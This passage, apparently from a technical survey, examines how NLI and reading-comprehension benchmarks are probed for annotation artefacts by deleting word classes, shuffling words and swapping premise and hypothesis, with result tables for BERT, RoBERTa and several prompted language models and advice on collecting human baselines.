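| Content words only | 89.2% | 92.5% |
| Numbered word-class labels instead of words | | 47.4% |
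| Only the passage sentences most similar to the question | 69.6% | |
| All passage words shuffled | 61.6% | 80.1% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 78.5% | 91.8% |
| Sentences in random order | 95.4% | |
| Random numbers instead of the real ones | 97.2% | |
| No logical words, such as "not" and "every" | 98.7% | |
| No pronouns | 99.1% | |
| No causal words, such as "because" | 99.6% | |

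BERT lost only about a tenth of its score when the passage contained nothing but content words. Sugawara and colleagues conclude that most of the questions BERT had solved do not require grammatical or complex reasoning. Retraining raised the average score in all three conditions where they tried it, with the largest gain on shuffled passages. RACE, a collection of English exams, was an exception in two of them. After retraining on content words, BERT's accuracy on RACE was 58.4%, down from 62.0%, apparently because training had not converged.

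The score with only function words looks like evidence that these words are useful too. But the researchers also removed the passage entirely from the multiple-choice tests:

| Dataset | Intact | Function words only | No passage | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 52.7% | 44.0% | 40.3% | 25% |
| MCTest | 87.8% | 32.2% | 32.5% | 25% |
| MultiRC | 78.0% | 61.9% | 61.7% | 50% |
| RACE | 68.8% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 25% |
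| SWAG | 85.4% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 25% |

With only function words left in the passage, BERT kept 79% of its MultiRC score but only 43% of its accuracy above chance. It kept 42% with no passage at all, so the function words added almost nothing, and most of the surviving accuracy must have come from the question and the answer options. On SWAG, BERT scored 62.1% from the options alone. Sugawara and colleagues suspect a leak, because BERT and the language model that generated SWAG's options had trained on the same collection of books.

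An NLI experiment needs the same kind of baseline. If accuracy without nouns is no higher than accuracy with an empty premise, the remaining premise words do not improve the model's predictions.

#### Checks by human annotators

To interpret the scores, the researchers took 40 questions that BERT had answered correctly in their original form, 20 from SQuAD and 20 from RACE. Annotators judged whether each damaged question was still solvable, meaning they could find a reasonable basis for the answer in the passage.

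| Damage | SQuAD, people | SQuAD, BERT | RACE, people | RACE, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words only | 100% | 86.7% | 95% | 90% |
| Word-class labels | 70% | 77.6% | 10% | 25% |
| Passage words shuffled | 40% | 53.3% | 30% | 75% |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 70% | 70.5% | 75% | 85% |

People could solve nearly all the questions from content words, so artefacts aren't needed to explain BERT's success there. The most suspicious result is on shuffled RACE passages, where BERT scored 75% and people could solve 30% of the questions. However, BERT's score includes lucky guesses, whereas a question counts as solvable for people only if they can find a basis for the answer. Someone who could solve 30% of the questions and guessed the rest among four options would score 47.5%, which reduces the gap from 45 points to 27.5. The same correction removes BERT's lead for word-class labels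 on RACE, where people would score 32.5% and BERT scored 25%.

The annotators also judged whether they could restore the missing material and whether the answer depended on it. They could guess the missing function words in 55% of the SQuAD questions and 15% of the RACE questions, but never needed them to answer. They could restore almost nothing after the other kinds of damage. They therefore found no question that BERT might have solved by restoring material the answer depended on.

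Finding none in 20 questions per dataset is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The researchers also admit that annotators find it hard to ignore words they have mentally restored. The result may not hold for missing nouns, which are harder to guess than function words but more likely to determine an NLI label.

### Comparing people and models pair by pair

Sugawara and colleagues sort damaged questions by whether only people, only the model, both or neither can solve them. If both can, they consider the question too easy because it doesn't require the skill being tested. In a test for NLI artefacts, the same outcome is reassuring because people who have never seen the dataset also had some reason to choose the label.

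| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | The remaining words probably support the label | The model may be unused to damaged text, or may have relied on a deleted cue |
| People wrong | An artefact, a lucky guess, or reconstruction that people could not manage | The pair probably needed the deleted words |

With three labels, lucky guesses will fill part of every cell. Suppose people mislabel 150 noun-less pairs and the model gets 90 of these right. (The numbers are invented.) If the model knows k of the labels and guesses the rest,

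k + (150 − k)/3 = 90

so k = 60. About 60 pairs then need an explanation such as an artefact, and researchers could test them by editing the premise. People make lucky guesses too, so some pairs in the top row also lack a real basis for the label.

#### A human baseline for shortened SNLI hypotheses

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, collected one of the few human baselines for NLI pairs with missing words. They took SNLI pairs that a neural model had labelled correctly and kept deleting the least important word of the hypothesis, as long as the model's answer stayed the same. This shortened the hypotheses to an average of 1.5 words. One group of crowd workers labelled the original pairs and another labelled the shortened ones.

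| Correct label | People, original | People, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| Neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| Contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| Average | 69.3% | 47.0% |

The workers' retained share is (47.0 − 33.3) / (69.3 − 33.3), or 0.38. The model's is 1, because the procedure made only deletions that left its answer unchanged. This gap can't be used as an estimate for noun removal, because the procedure always kept whatever the model was using.

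People did not guess evenly across the labels. Their accuracy on entailments fell below one third, while accuracy on neutral pairs hardly changed, so they were apparently reluctant to call a fragment an entailment. People also found the original pairs harder than one might expect, particularly the neutral ones. Without the group that labelled intact pairs, all errors on the shortened pairs would look like effects of the deletion.

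Judgements of whether a text makes sense give a rougher comparison. When Gupta and colleagues deleted half the words of MNLI hypotheses, RoBERTa kept 69.4% of its predictions, although workers had judged 86% of such texts meaningless. If RoBERTa had kept every prediction on the readable 14% and guessed on the rest, it would have kept only about 43%. The difference suggests that it was using something other than the remaining meaning, though again the deletion had spared the words that mattered most to the model.

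### How to collect a human baseline

The human baseline for NLI pairs with their nouns removed should come from people who label those same pairs. Human accuracy on shuffled pairs can't replace it, because shuffling keeps every word.

1. Draw about 300 test pairs at random, with 100 for each label. Include pairs that the model got wrong, since a sample of its successes would favour the model.
2. Use the exact text that the model received. If the program deleted words without marking the gaps, people should not see any marks either.
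3. Split the workers into two groups. Give each group half of the pairs intact and the other half damaged, then swap the halves for the other group, so that nobody sees both versions of a pair.
4. Tell workers that words are missing and that they must choose one of the three labels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, examples and answer format as the AI system.
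5. Decide whether to show damaged practice pairs with their labels. Without them, the test resembles corrupt-test. With them, it is closer to corrupt-both, and workers might start to learn the dataset's cues.
6. Collect five answers per pair. Report the average accuracy of individual workers as well as that of the majority vote, which will usually be higher.
7. After each label, ask whether the worker was guessing and which words supported the answer. Then ask them to suggest the missing nouns. Asking earlier would encourage them to reconstruct the sentence.
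8. Calculate the retained share for people and for the model on the same 300 pairs, and count how often each chose each label.

If people scored 90% on intact pairs and 50% on damaged ones, their retained share would be 0.29. The standard error of the damaged score would be 2.9 points, or about 0.05 in the retained share. That is precise enough to detect a large gap between people and the model, but not to rank word classes with similar retained shares.

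In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) gave non-expert workers brief instructions and 20 examples for each GLUE task, and the workers averaged 87.1. *SuperGLUE* (2019), a later set of benchmarks, let workers check their practice answers and admitted only those who did at least as well as the median. Stricter selection will probably raise accuracy on intact pairs, but its effect on the retained share is harder to predict.

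*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that human baselines like these are unreliable. The RTE baseline, for example, was measured on 100 test items. Poor reporting makes such problems hard to spot. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports of 101 benchmarks for models that process images and text, and found that 49 gave a human baseline but only one stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, calls for reports to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under. A corruption study should also state whether participants had seen NLI data before, because someone who has labelled thousands of SNLI pairs may have learned its artefacts as well as BERT has.

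## Running other input tests alongside and weighing what they prove

Removing a word class exposes only the cues that survive the removal, so a dataset can pass the test and still have others. Talman and colleagues recommend four checks as a minimum for any new NLI dataset:

| Check | What it destroys | What it keeps | Cues it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only baseline | The premise | The whole hypothesis | Any cue that involves both sentences, such as the number of words they share |
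| Shuffling the words | Word order | Every word, and the length of each sentence | Set phrases and other cues that depend on order |
| Swapping premise and hypothesis | The role of each sentence | Both sentences in full | Cues that work in either direction, such as shared words |
| Removing a word class | All words of that class | The other words, in order | Cues that include a deleted word |

The main warning sign in the swapping test is a fall in accuracy on contradictions, whereas in the other three tests it is accuracy that stays high.

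### Shuffling the words

*Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) shuffled the words of one sentence in each example from six two-label GLUE tasks. It used only examples that a model had labelled correctly, with equal numbers for each label, so accuracy started at 100%. Averaged over BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a BERT variant), accuracy fell to 75.7% on RTE and 89.4% on QNLI. The paper reports that 75% to 90% of correct predictions survived in five of the six tasks, but guessing alone would preserve 50%. The models kept 0.51 of their accuracy above that baseline on RTE and 0.79 on QNLI. The experiment left out MNLI, which has three labels.

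#### One hundred shuffles of every pair

Sinha and colleagues tested MNLI by shuffling both sentences in each pair so that no word kept its original position. They made 100 different versions of each pair. They dropped every pair with a sentence of fewer than six tokens, because very short sentences don't have enough possible orders. This removed about a third of the matched MNLI pairs and over 60% of the SNLI pairs.

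A model "accepts" a shuffled version if it gives that version the correct label of the original pair. For each pair i, let

aᵢ = number of accepted versions / 100

Sinha and colleagues build four measures from this:

- Maximum accuracy is the share of pairs with at least one accepted version.
- Random-baseline accuracy is the share of pairs for which aᵢ is above one third.
- Pᶜ is the average aᵢ over pairs that the model labelled correctly when they were intact.
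- Pᶠ is the average aᵢ over pairs that it labelled wrongly when they were intact, but that have at least one accepted version.

These are the results for RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on MNLI:

| Development or test set | Intact accuracy | Maximum accuracy | Random-baseline accuracy | Pᶜ | Pᶠ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 90.6% | 98.7% | 79.4% | 70.7% | 38.3% |
| SNLI test | 88.3% | 98.8% | 82.8% | 76.0% | 40.7% |
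| ANLI round 1 | 45.6% | 89.7% | 36.4% | 39.2% | 28.6% |

The 98.7% is the figure that Sinha and colleagues emphasise, and it greatly overstates how little RoBERTa cares about word order. It gives the model 100 attempts at each pair and counts the best one. If a model guessed evenly and independently each time, its chance of getting at least one version right would be

1 − (2/3)¹⁰⁰

which differs from 1 by less than a billionth of a billionth times three. Even a model that was right on only 5% of the versions of each pair would score 99.4%. The three ideal responses to a meaningless pair come out in a strange order:

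| Response to shuffled pairs | Average accuracy | Maximum accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Even guessing | 33.3% | 100% |
| As if the pair were intact | 90.6% | 90.6% |

By this measure, a model that guesses looks less sensitive to word order than one that ignores it. Sinha and colleagues point out that RoBERTa was usually very confident in its answers, so it was not spreading its probability evenly over the labels. But a model that confidently switches labels from one word order to the next will also score close to 100%. On ANLI's first round, for example, RoBERTa has a maximum accuracy of 89.7%, although it kept the correct label for only 39.2% of the shuffled versions of pairs it had originally got right, which is not much better than guessing.

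Average accuracy over all the shuffled versions is more informative, and the published figures allow an estimate. On MNLI, 90.6% of pairs were right when intact, and between 8.1% and 9.4% were wrong but had an accepted version. The average is therefore between

0.906 × 0.707 + 0.081 × 0.383 = 67.2%

and 67.7%, if the intact accuracy also holds for the longer pairs that remained. That is a retained share of about 0.6. BERT-base retained 0.72 when Talman and colleagues deleted the nouns, as did RoBERTa-base in their 2022 study. Shuffling may therefore do more harm than losing every noun, although both of those models are smaller than RoBERTa-large.

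A model that treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words would have a Pᶜ of 100% and a Pᶠ of zero. None of the six models in the study had these scores, though InferSent's Pᶜ of 84.2% was closer than RoBERTa's. InferSent is an older sentence encoder.

#### Can a model put the words back in order?

The models built on the same kind of network as BERT were more likely to accept a shuffled sentence if it kept some neighbouring words together or placed words next to their usual word classes. Sinha and colleagues suspect that the models partly reconstruct the original sentence.

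Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, tested a version of this idea. They trained a model to unshuffle sentences from Wikipedia, and measured how much the shuffled words reveal about the original order:

PMI(s, t) = log₂ [ q(s | t) / p(s) ]

Here s is the original sentence, t is the shuffled one, q(s | t) is the probability the unshuffling model gives the original, and p(s) is the probability an ordinary language model gives it. As a check, they used sentences like "Sam throws the rock", in which only one order makes sense, and sentences like "Sam beats John", in which two do. The unshuffling model restored 94.8% of the first set and 50.6% of the second, about what choosing at random between the two orders would give.

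They then shuffled examples from seven tasks. RoBERTa was more likely to keep its answer when the original order was easy to recover, though the 95% interval for the overall effect runs from −0.09 to 3.67, which just includes zero. The effect varied by task. On SST-2, RoBERTa nearly always kept its answer, while on RTE its consistency dropped to nearly random for the sentences hardest to restore.

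If a model's answer stays the same after the words are shuffled, this can mean that the label never depended on word order or that the model reconstructed the original order. Deletion has the same ambiguity, but reconstruction is easier after shuffling because all the words are still there.

#### Two experts on shuffled pairs

Sinha and colleagues also gave two NLI experts 200 shuffled MNLI pairs. Before shuffling, RoBERTa had labelled half of the pairs correctly and half incorrectly.

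| | All 200 pairs | RoBERTa right on the intact pair | RoBERTa wrong on the intact pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 58.1% | 64.9% | 51.5% |
| Second expert | 37.8% | 41.1% | 34.9% |

The study concludes that the experts did much worse than RoBERTa. RoBERTa scored 100% on these pairs only because the researchers had picked shuffled versions that it accepted. A fairer figure is its 70.7% on all the shuffled versions of pairs it had originally got right. The first expert scored 64.9% on pairs of that kind, with a margin of error of about ten points, so there may be no real difference. The comparison could still be biased towards the expert if the versions that RoBERTa accepted were also easier for people to read.

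The second expert did little better than guessing. Two people whose scores differ by 20 points can't establish how well humans read shuffled sentences, and neither labelled any intact pairs for comparison.

#### Training a model to be unsure about shuffled sentences

To reduce acceptance, Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI with one shuffled copy of each pair. The training rewarded it for labelling the intact pair correctly and for being as uncertain as possible about the shuffled one:

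loss = −log p(correct label | intact pair) − entropy of the prediction for the shuffled pair

The entropy is highest when the model gives each label a probability of one third. Maximum accuracy on matched MNLI fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on intact pairs barely changed, from 90.5% to 90.8%.

A model that gives every shuffled pair the same label gets a maximum accuracy of one third, so the new model probably gave nearly all of them the same label. Sinha and colleagues see room for improvement because the figure isn't close to zero. But to reach zero, a model would have to avoid the correct label in all 100 versions of every pair, which it could do only if it could identify that label.

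The experiment shows that MNLI does not force a model to accept shuffled sentences, but it doesn't show that the new model makes more use of word order when it labels intact ones. The model may only have learned to recognise shuffled text and give a default answer. Training could undermine the word-class removal test in the same way. If a model were trained to give uncertain predictions on sentences without nouns, its retained share could drop to zero even though MNLI still contained all its artefacts and the model still used them on intact pairs.

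Sinha and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on shuffled MNLI pairs and tested it on intact ones, where it scored 87.7%. They take this as further evidence that models treat sentences as bags of words, but a high score after training on corrupted data can't show that.

#### Shuffled ANLI

Talman and colleagues shuffled the words in ANLI's test pairs, first individually and then in blocks of two or three neighbouring words. The table gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy, with the retained share in brackets.

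| Test pairs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| Single words shuffled | 35.5% (0.05) | 33.8% (0.03) | 36.0% (0.24) |
| Blocks of two shuffled | 45.4% (0.30) | 39.8% (0.42) | 37.1% (0.34) |
| Blocks of three shuffled | 49.4% (0.40) | 40.7% (0.47) | 38.4% (0.46) |

In the first round, shuffling single words leaves RoBERTa close to chance. It does even more harm than removing the nouns, which left 43.7%.

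Talman and colleagues cite this as more evidence that ANLI is better than MNLI. They compare it with the GLUE results of Pham and colleagues, who had not tested MNLI. Sinha and colleagues' data include MNLI, and the difference between about 0.6 and 0.05 is large. Some of it could come from length, since a long ANLI premise has far more possible word orders than a short MNLI one and is harder to put back in order.

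A low score on shuffled pairs does not show that ANLI is free of artefacts. In the first round, RoBERTa trained on the hypotheses alone scored 49.7%, 14 points more than the full model scored on both sentences with the words shuffled. The hypotheses therefore contain cues that the shuffling test did not detect. Retraining on shuffled pairs might have revealed some of them, because BERT recovered most of SNLI's usable information that way.

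### Swapping premise and hypothesis

Wang, Sun and Xing (2018), in *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, proposed a test that leaves both sentences in ordinary English. They exchange premise and hypothesis, keep the old label, and expect a different result for each label:

- **Contradiction** should stay correct. If A rules out B, then B rules out A.
- **Entailment** should usually become wrong. "A nurse is pushing an empty wheelchair" entails "A nurse is pushing a wheelchair", but the reverse does not follow.
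- **Neutral** should usually stay correct, though this is an assumption.

The assumption that neutral pairs stay neutral when premise and hypothesis are swapped is doubtful. Wang and colleagues mention the premise "I bought books" and the hypothesis "I bought 5 books", a neutral pair that becomes an entailment when swapped. They argue that such cases must be rare because most models lost about as much accuracy on neutral pairs as on contradictions. This reasoning is circular because it uses the models' results to validate the labels that are supposed to test them. Workers often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a detail to the premise, and whenever they repeated the rest of it, the swap produces an entailment, which leaves contradiction as the only label with a firm prediction.

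The table shows how six models from before BERT did on the test set, before and after the swap.

| Model | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 85.6% → 8.0% | 65.9% → 58.9% | 74.0% → 58.0% |
| InferSent | 88.0% → 8.7% | 79.5% → 71.2% | 85.9% → 68.2% |
| DGA | 85.4% → 42.2% | 70.0% → 61.9% | 71.1% → 65.0% |
| ESIM | 88.4% → 32.4% | 80.1% → 72.0% | 86.1% → 70.1% |
| KIM | 89.5% → 9.5% | 78.1% → 67.5% | 84.5% → 79.6% |
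| ADV | 85.4% → 86.0% | 70.5% → 50.7% | 75.1% → 64.6% |

All six models did worse on contradictions when the premise and hypothesis were swapped. InferSent lost 17.7 points, while KIM, which could look up synonyms and antonyms in an outside resource, lost only 4.9. Relying on cues in the hypothesis would produce these drops, because the swap moves words like "nobody" to the premise. But each model still labelled at least 58% of the swapped contradictions correctly, so the models can't have relied on those cues alone.

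A large drop in the entailment score after the swap may not show that a model recognises the direction of inference. CBOW, which averages the vectors of a sentence's words and so ignores their order, fell from 85.6% to 8.0%, as a model that recognised the direction should. But the swap also makes the original premise the hypothesis, and premises tend to be longer and more detailed than the sentences workers wrote. Length and added detail are signs of a neutral pair, so these cues alone could make a model stop predicting entailment.

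ADV, whose training included extra examples generated from logical rules, had the opposite problem. It still called swapped pairs entailments 86.0% of the time, possibly because it relied on shared words, which are the same in either direction.

Wang and colleagues also tried swapping as a remedy. They trained models on MNLI with some or all of the neutral and contradictory pairs swapped, leaving the entailments alone. When they swapped all the neutral and contradictory pairs, ESIM's accuracy on test pairs with spelling errors fell from 57.1% to 37.4%, which surprised them because spelling has nothing to do with sentence order. The cause may be that when every pair except the entailments is swapped, the order reveals whether a pair is an entailment, and a model that learns this will fail on pairs in the normal order. InferSent's score on the same test fell by only about two points, so not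 every model learned to rely on order.

Another test uses the same sentence as both premise and hypothesis. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave language models statements from mathematical texts in this form and found that the models missed the entailment in only 3 of 2,312 pairs. The correct label is certain and requires no annotation. However, a model that only counted shared words would get every pair right.

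### Datasets that pass the tests and are still flawed

A dataset can also pass because its artefact is spread over both sentences. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* demonstrates this with altered copies of SNLI. One version puts a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, and the combination gives the label:

| Label | Code words in premise and hypothesis |
|---|---|
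| Entailment | A and B, C and D, or E and F |
| Neutral | A and D, C and F, or E and B |
| Contradiction | A and F, C and B, or E and D |

Each code word occurs equally often with every label, so a model given only one sentence can't use the code to predict the label, but a model given both can use it to score 100% without understanding either.

The same idea can defeat word-class removal. Suppose that someone has a large collection of correctly labelled pairs in which the premise mentions a man, a woman or a child, and the hypothesis mentions a park, a street or a beach. They keep only the pairs that fit this table:

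| | Park | Street | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Man** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **Woman** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |
| **Child** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |

Every label is still correct, but a model can now find it from two nouns. For comparison, imagine a second dataset with the same kind of code in the punctuation, where each sentence ends in a full stop, an exclamation mark or nothing. A model that used only the code would get these scores:

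| Input | Code in the nouns | Code in the punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% |
| Hypothesis only | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Premise only | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Words shuffled | 100% | 100% |
| No nouns | 33.3% | 100% |
| No verbs | 100% | 100% |

Word-class removal easily catches the punctuation code, which both partial-input baselines miss. The noun code disappears along with the nouns, so the retained share is zero and the dataset looks better than ANLI. The perfect score without verbs might still make someone suspicious. A third code word would hide that too. If the options for a noun, a verb and an adverb each count as 0, 1 or 2, and

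label = (noun + verb + adverb) mod 3

with 0, 1 and 2 standing for the three labels, then removing any one of those classes brings the model down to chance. Shuffling would still expose the code, because it keeps all the words.

Crowd workers would not produce anything so neat, but SNLI has a weaker cue of this kind. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* gave BERT the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%. That gain of 4.5 points is 15% of the 29.9 points that the hypothesis-only model had missed. BERT scored 88.3% with the full premise, so that one noun accounted for about a quarter of the gain from the premise.

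In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the last noun of the premise is "camera". The training data contain several pairs in which a child smiles at a camera and the hypothesis has a child crying, all of them contradictions. BERT answered "contradiction" with the noun and "entailment" without it. The study calls the extra noun an artefact because it looks useless to a person. This is slightly overstated, since people do tend to smile at cameras. In another example, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is about a boy playing with toys, which could include a toy train. Some of the 15% may therefore come from reasonable guesses about the rest of the premise. Either way, deleting the nouns would remove this cue, and the resulting loss of accuracy would count in SNLI's favour.

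### From a flaw in the data to a claim about a model

Input tests can support three different claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The data contain a cue that a model can learn | High accuracy from a model trained on input that has little else left, as in a hypothesis-only baseline |
| A particular model follows the cue | It keeps its answer when the cue stays but the correct label changes |
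| The model's benchmark score depends on the cue | Its accuracy falls on intact pairs where the cue is absent or misleading |

Corrupt-test does not fit neatly into any row because it tests a particular model, but on sentences with words removed. A model that does well without nouns may still use them when they are present.

The 600 edited examples of Srikanth and Rudinger test whether a model follows the cue. Half are the SNLI pairs with rewritten premises described earlier, and RoBERTa's accuracy on them depended on which label the edit changed to which:

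| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

Each figure comes from 50 pairs, so the margin of error for the 42% is about 14 points, but it is still clearly lower than the rest. RoBERTa may have kept treating an added detail in the hypothesis as a sign of neutral even when the new premise confirmed it. For the other five changes, its predicted label mostly changed to match the new premise.

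The other 300 examples come from a related task with two labels, where new information makes a hypothesis either more or less likely. RoBERTa got about 76% of these right after the edits, against 24.3% for a bag-of-words model. Perfect scores were unrealistic on either half. A second person labelled the edited examples without seeing the intended labels, and agreement on the SNLI half was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. With three equally common labels, that means the two people agreed on about 85% of the pairs.

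*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* reaches a less reassuring conclusion with a method that needs no hand-written edits. It takes the pairs that a model labels entailment or contradiction, replaces each premise with a random one from the same dataset, and counts how often the model changes its answer. Two unrelated sentences should be neutral, so a model that uses the premise should nearly always change its answer. The researchers checked 50 of the new pairs from each dataset by hand, and for the three NLI datasets below, changing the answer was correct for every pair they checked.

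| Dataset | Best hypothesis-only score above the majority class | Models that changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 10.5 points | 97.0% to 100% of the time |
| WANLI | 7.4 points | 97.8% to 99.8% |
| MNLI | 26.3 points | 46.9% to 81.8% |

WANLI is a later NLI dataset with the same three labels as MNLI. When the premise had nothing to do with the hypothesis, RoBERTa-large changed its answer 69.8% of the time on MNLI. In the other 30% of cases, it still answered "entailment" or "contradiction".

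The two experiments test different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Srikanth and Rudinger's. Their edited premises contain a reason for the new label, such as a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, while a random premise contains no reason for any label except neutral. A model could do fairly well on the edited premises and badly on the random ones if it used the premise when it was informative and otherwise relied on the wording of the hypothesis. The datasets also differ. The random-premise study had to drop SNLI because only 70% of the new pairs checked were neutral. Two captions about a man or a woman seem to describe the same person, so a random premise often contradicts the hypothesis.

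A strong partial-input baseline does not always mean that models given the full input ignore part of it. On QQP, a duplicate-question task, a model that saw only one of the two questions scored 78.8%, well above the 63.2% from always choosing the majority class. Yet every model that received both questions changed its answer at least 97% of the time when one of them was replaced. However, randomly paired questions share few words, so a model that relied entirely on shared words would also pass this test. The study also leaves out pairs that a model labels neutral, where the test would not reveal reliance on a cue.

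Training can remove the symptom here too. The researchers added pairs with random premises, labelled neutral, to MNLI's training data. Google's T5-large then changed its answer 99.7% of the time instead of 71.5%, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 89.3%. MNLI's original pairs still had all their cues, so learning from them does not have to make a model inattentive to the premise. But noticing that two sentences are about different subjects is much easier than working out what follows from a relevant premise, and the better score may reflect only the easier skill.

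Recent results suggest that newer models rely less on cues in the hypothesis. De Paiva and colleagues found that current language models were less prone than the previous generation to labelling the mathematical hypotheses in their new corpus without using the premise. These models had not been trained on the corpus and so could not have learned its particular cues, which makes the finding hard to compare with results for fine-tuned models.

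Models' written reasoning is another kind of evidence. When Balepur and colleagues gave reasoning models multiple-choice options without the question, reasoning improved their accuracy about half the time, and its length hardly mattered. They tested whether the written reasoning was faithful to how the models reached their answers, then used it to identify the models' strategies. They suggest using it to separate flawed questions from legitimate guesswork. In NLI, one could ask a model to explain its label for a hypothesis with no premise. An explanation that "nobody" usually signals a contradiction would point to an artefact, whereas a sensible guess at the missing premise would not.

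## Running the test on prompted language models

BERT and RoBERTa learned NLI from hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs. A prompted language model is given written instructions, sometimes with a few examples, without any change to its parameters. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran the word-class test on eight prompted models. After each pair they asked, "Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or neither?", and told the model to answer in one word.

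A prompted model has not been fine-tuned on the dataset's training pairs, so it has had less chance to learn that "nobody" often appears in pairs labelled contradiction. If BERT's accuracy without nouns came mainly from such cues, removing nouns should reduce a prompted model's accuracy more than it reduced BERT's, unless the prompted model's pretraining or instruction tuning included the benchmark.

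Large models are also better at repairing damaged text, which should make the fall smaller. Suppose the label depends on nouns in a share p of the pairs that a model solves when they are intact, and the model can restore enough of the text in a share r of those. Then

retained share = 1 − p(1 − r)

If p is 0.6, repairing a quarter of the affected pairs raises the retained share from 0.40 to 0.55, even though the dataset does not change.

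A prompted model can also reply that a pair makes no sense. If the experimenter counts that reply as an error, accuracy can fall below chance. A model that scored 80% on intact pairs and rejected every corrupted pair would score zero on the corrupted set, and its retained share would be (0 − 33.3) / (80 − 33.3), or −0.71. If the same model had to choose a label, it might answer neutral every time and score one third.

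### Accuracy with and without nouns

Developers of large models rarely report NLI scores, so most figures come from independent studies. These are Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's results from November 2026, with fine-tuned RoBERTa for comparison. The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds.

| Model | Intact MNLI | Intact ANLI | Retained without nouns, MNLI | Retained without nouns, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
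| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 56.1% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 51.4% | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 55.6% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 77.9% | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% | 0.36 | 0.23 |

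None of the eight models is among the strongest of late 2026. All eight kept more of their accuracy on MNLI than on ANLI, as RoBERTa did. This is much better evidence that the datasets differ than the original comparison, which used a different model for each dataset.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis single out Grok, the only model that reasons before answering, as an exception to the pattern. Mistral kept only 1.6 times as much on MNLI as on ANLI, although they write that every system except Grok kept at least twice as much. Grok's two shares differ by 0.05, with a margin of error of at least 0.15 because it labelled only 400 pairs per task. Mistral's two shares differ by 0.13, so the data can't show that reasoning accounts for Grok's smaller gap.

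*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) had found NLI harder for prompted models. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models without instruction tuning, and most did poorly on MNLI until the prompt included at least one example. None passed 70% on ANLI's third round. By 2026, the two OLMo models, also without instruction tuning, reached 89% on MNLI with no examples in the prompt. The two studies used different prompts, so better models may not explain the whole improvement.

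Models that score near 90% on MNLI may have little room to improve. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the premise-hypothesis pairs that the largest Llama model got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one.

### A prompted model with BERT's profile

OLMo's results for other word classes are surprisingly close to those of BERT, which Talman and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI for ten passes. The table shows retained shares when only the test pairs are corrupted.

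| Version | BERT, MNLI | OLMo 3 32B, MNLI | OLMo 3 32B, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nouns | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| No verbs | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| No adjectives | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| No adverbs | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| No determiners | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| No pronouns | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| No numerals | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| No conjunctions | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Only nouns and verbs | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

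On MNLI, the two models never differ by more than 0.02. If BERT had kept its accuracy by relying on artefacts learned in fine-tuning, a model without that fine-tuning should have lost more. Either the remaining words often support the label by their ordinary meaning, or OLMo had learned MNLI's artefacts from NLI training pairs in its training data. Its high score without examples would fit the second explanation, but doesn't prove it.

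According to the expert annotations described earlier, about a third of ANLI's labels depend on numerical reasoning, so the predicted retained share without numerals is 0.67. The ANLI column shows retained shares close to this, from 0.65 to 0.71, for the four models with downloadable parameters (the two OLMo models, Qwen and Muse Glimmer).

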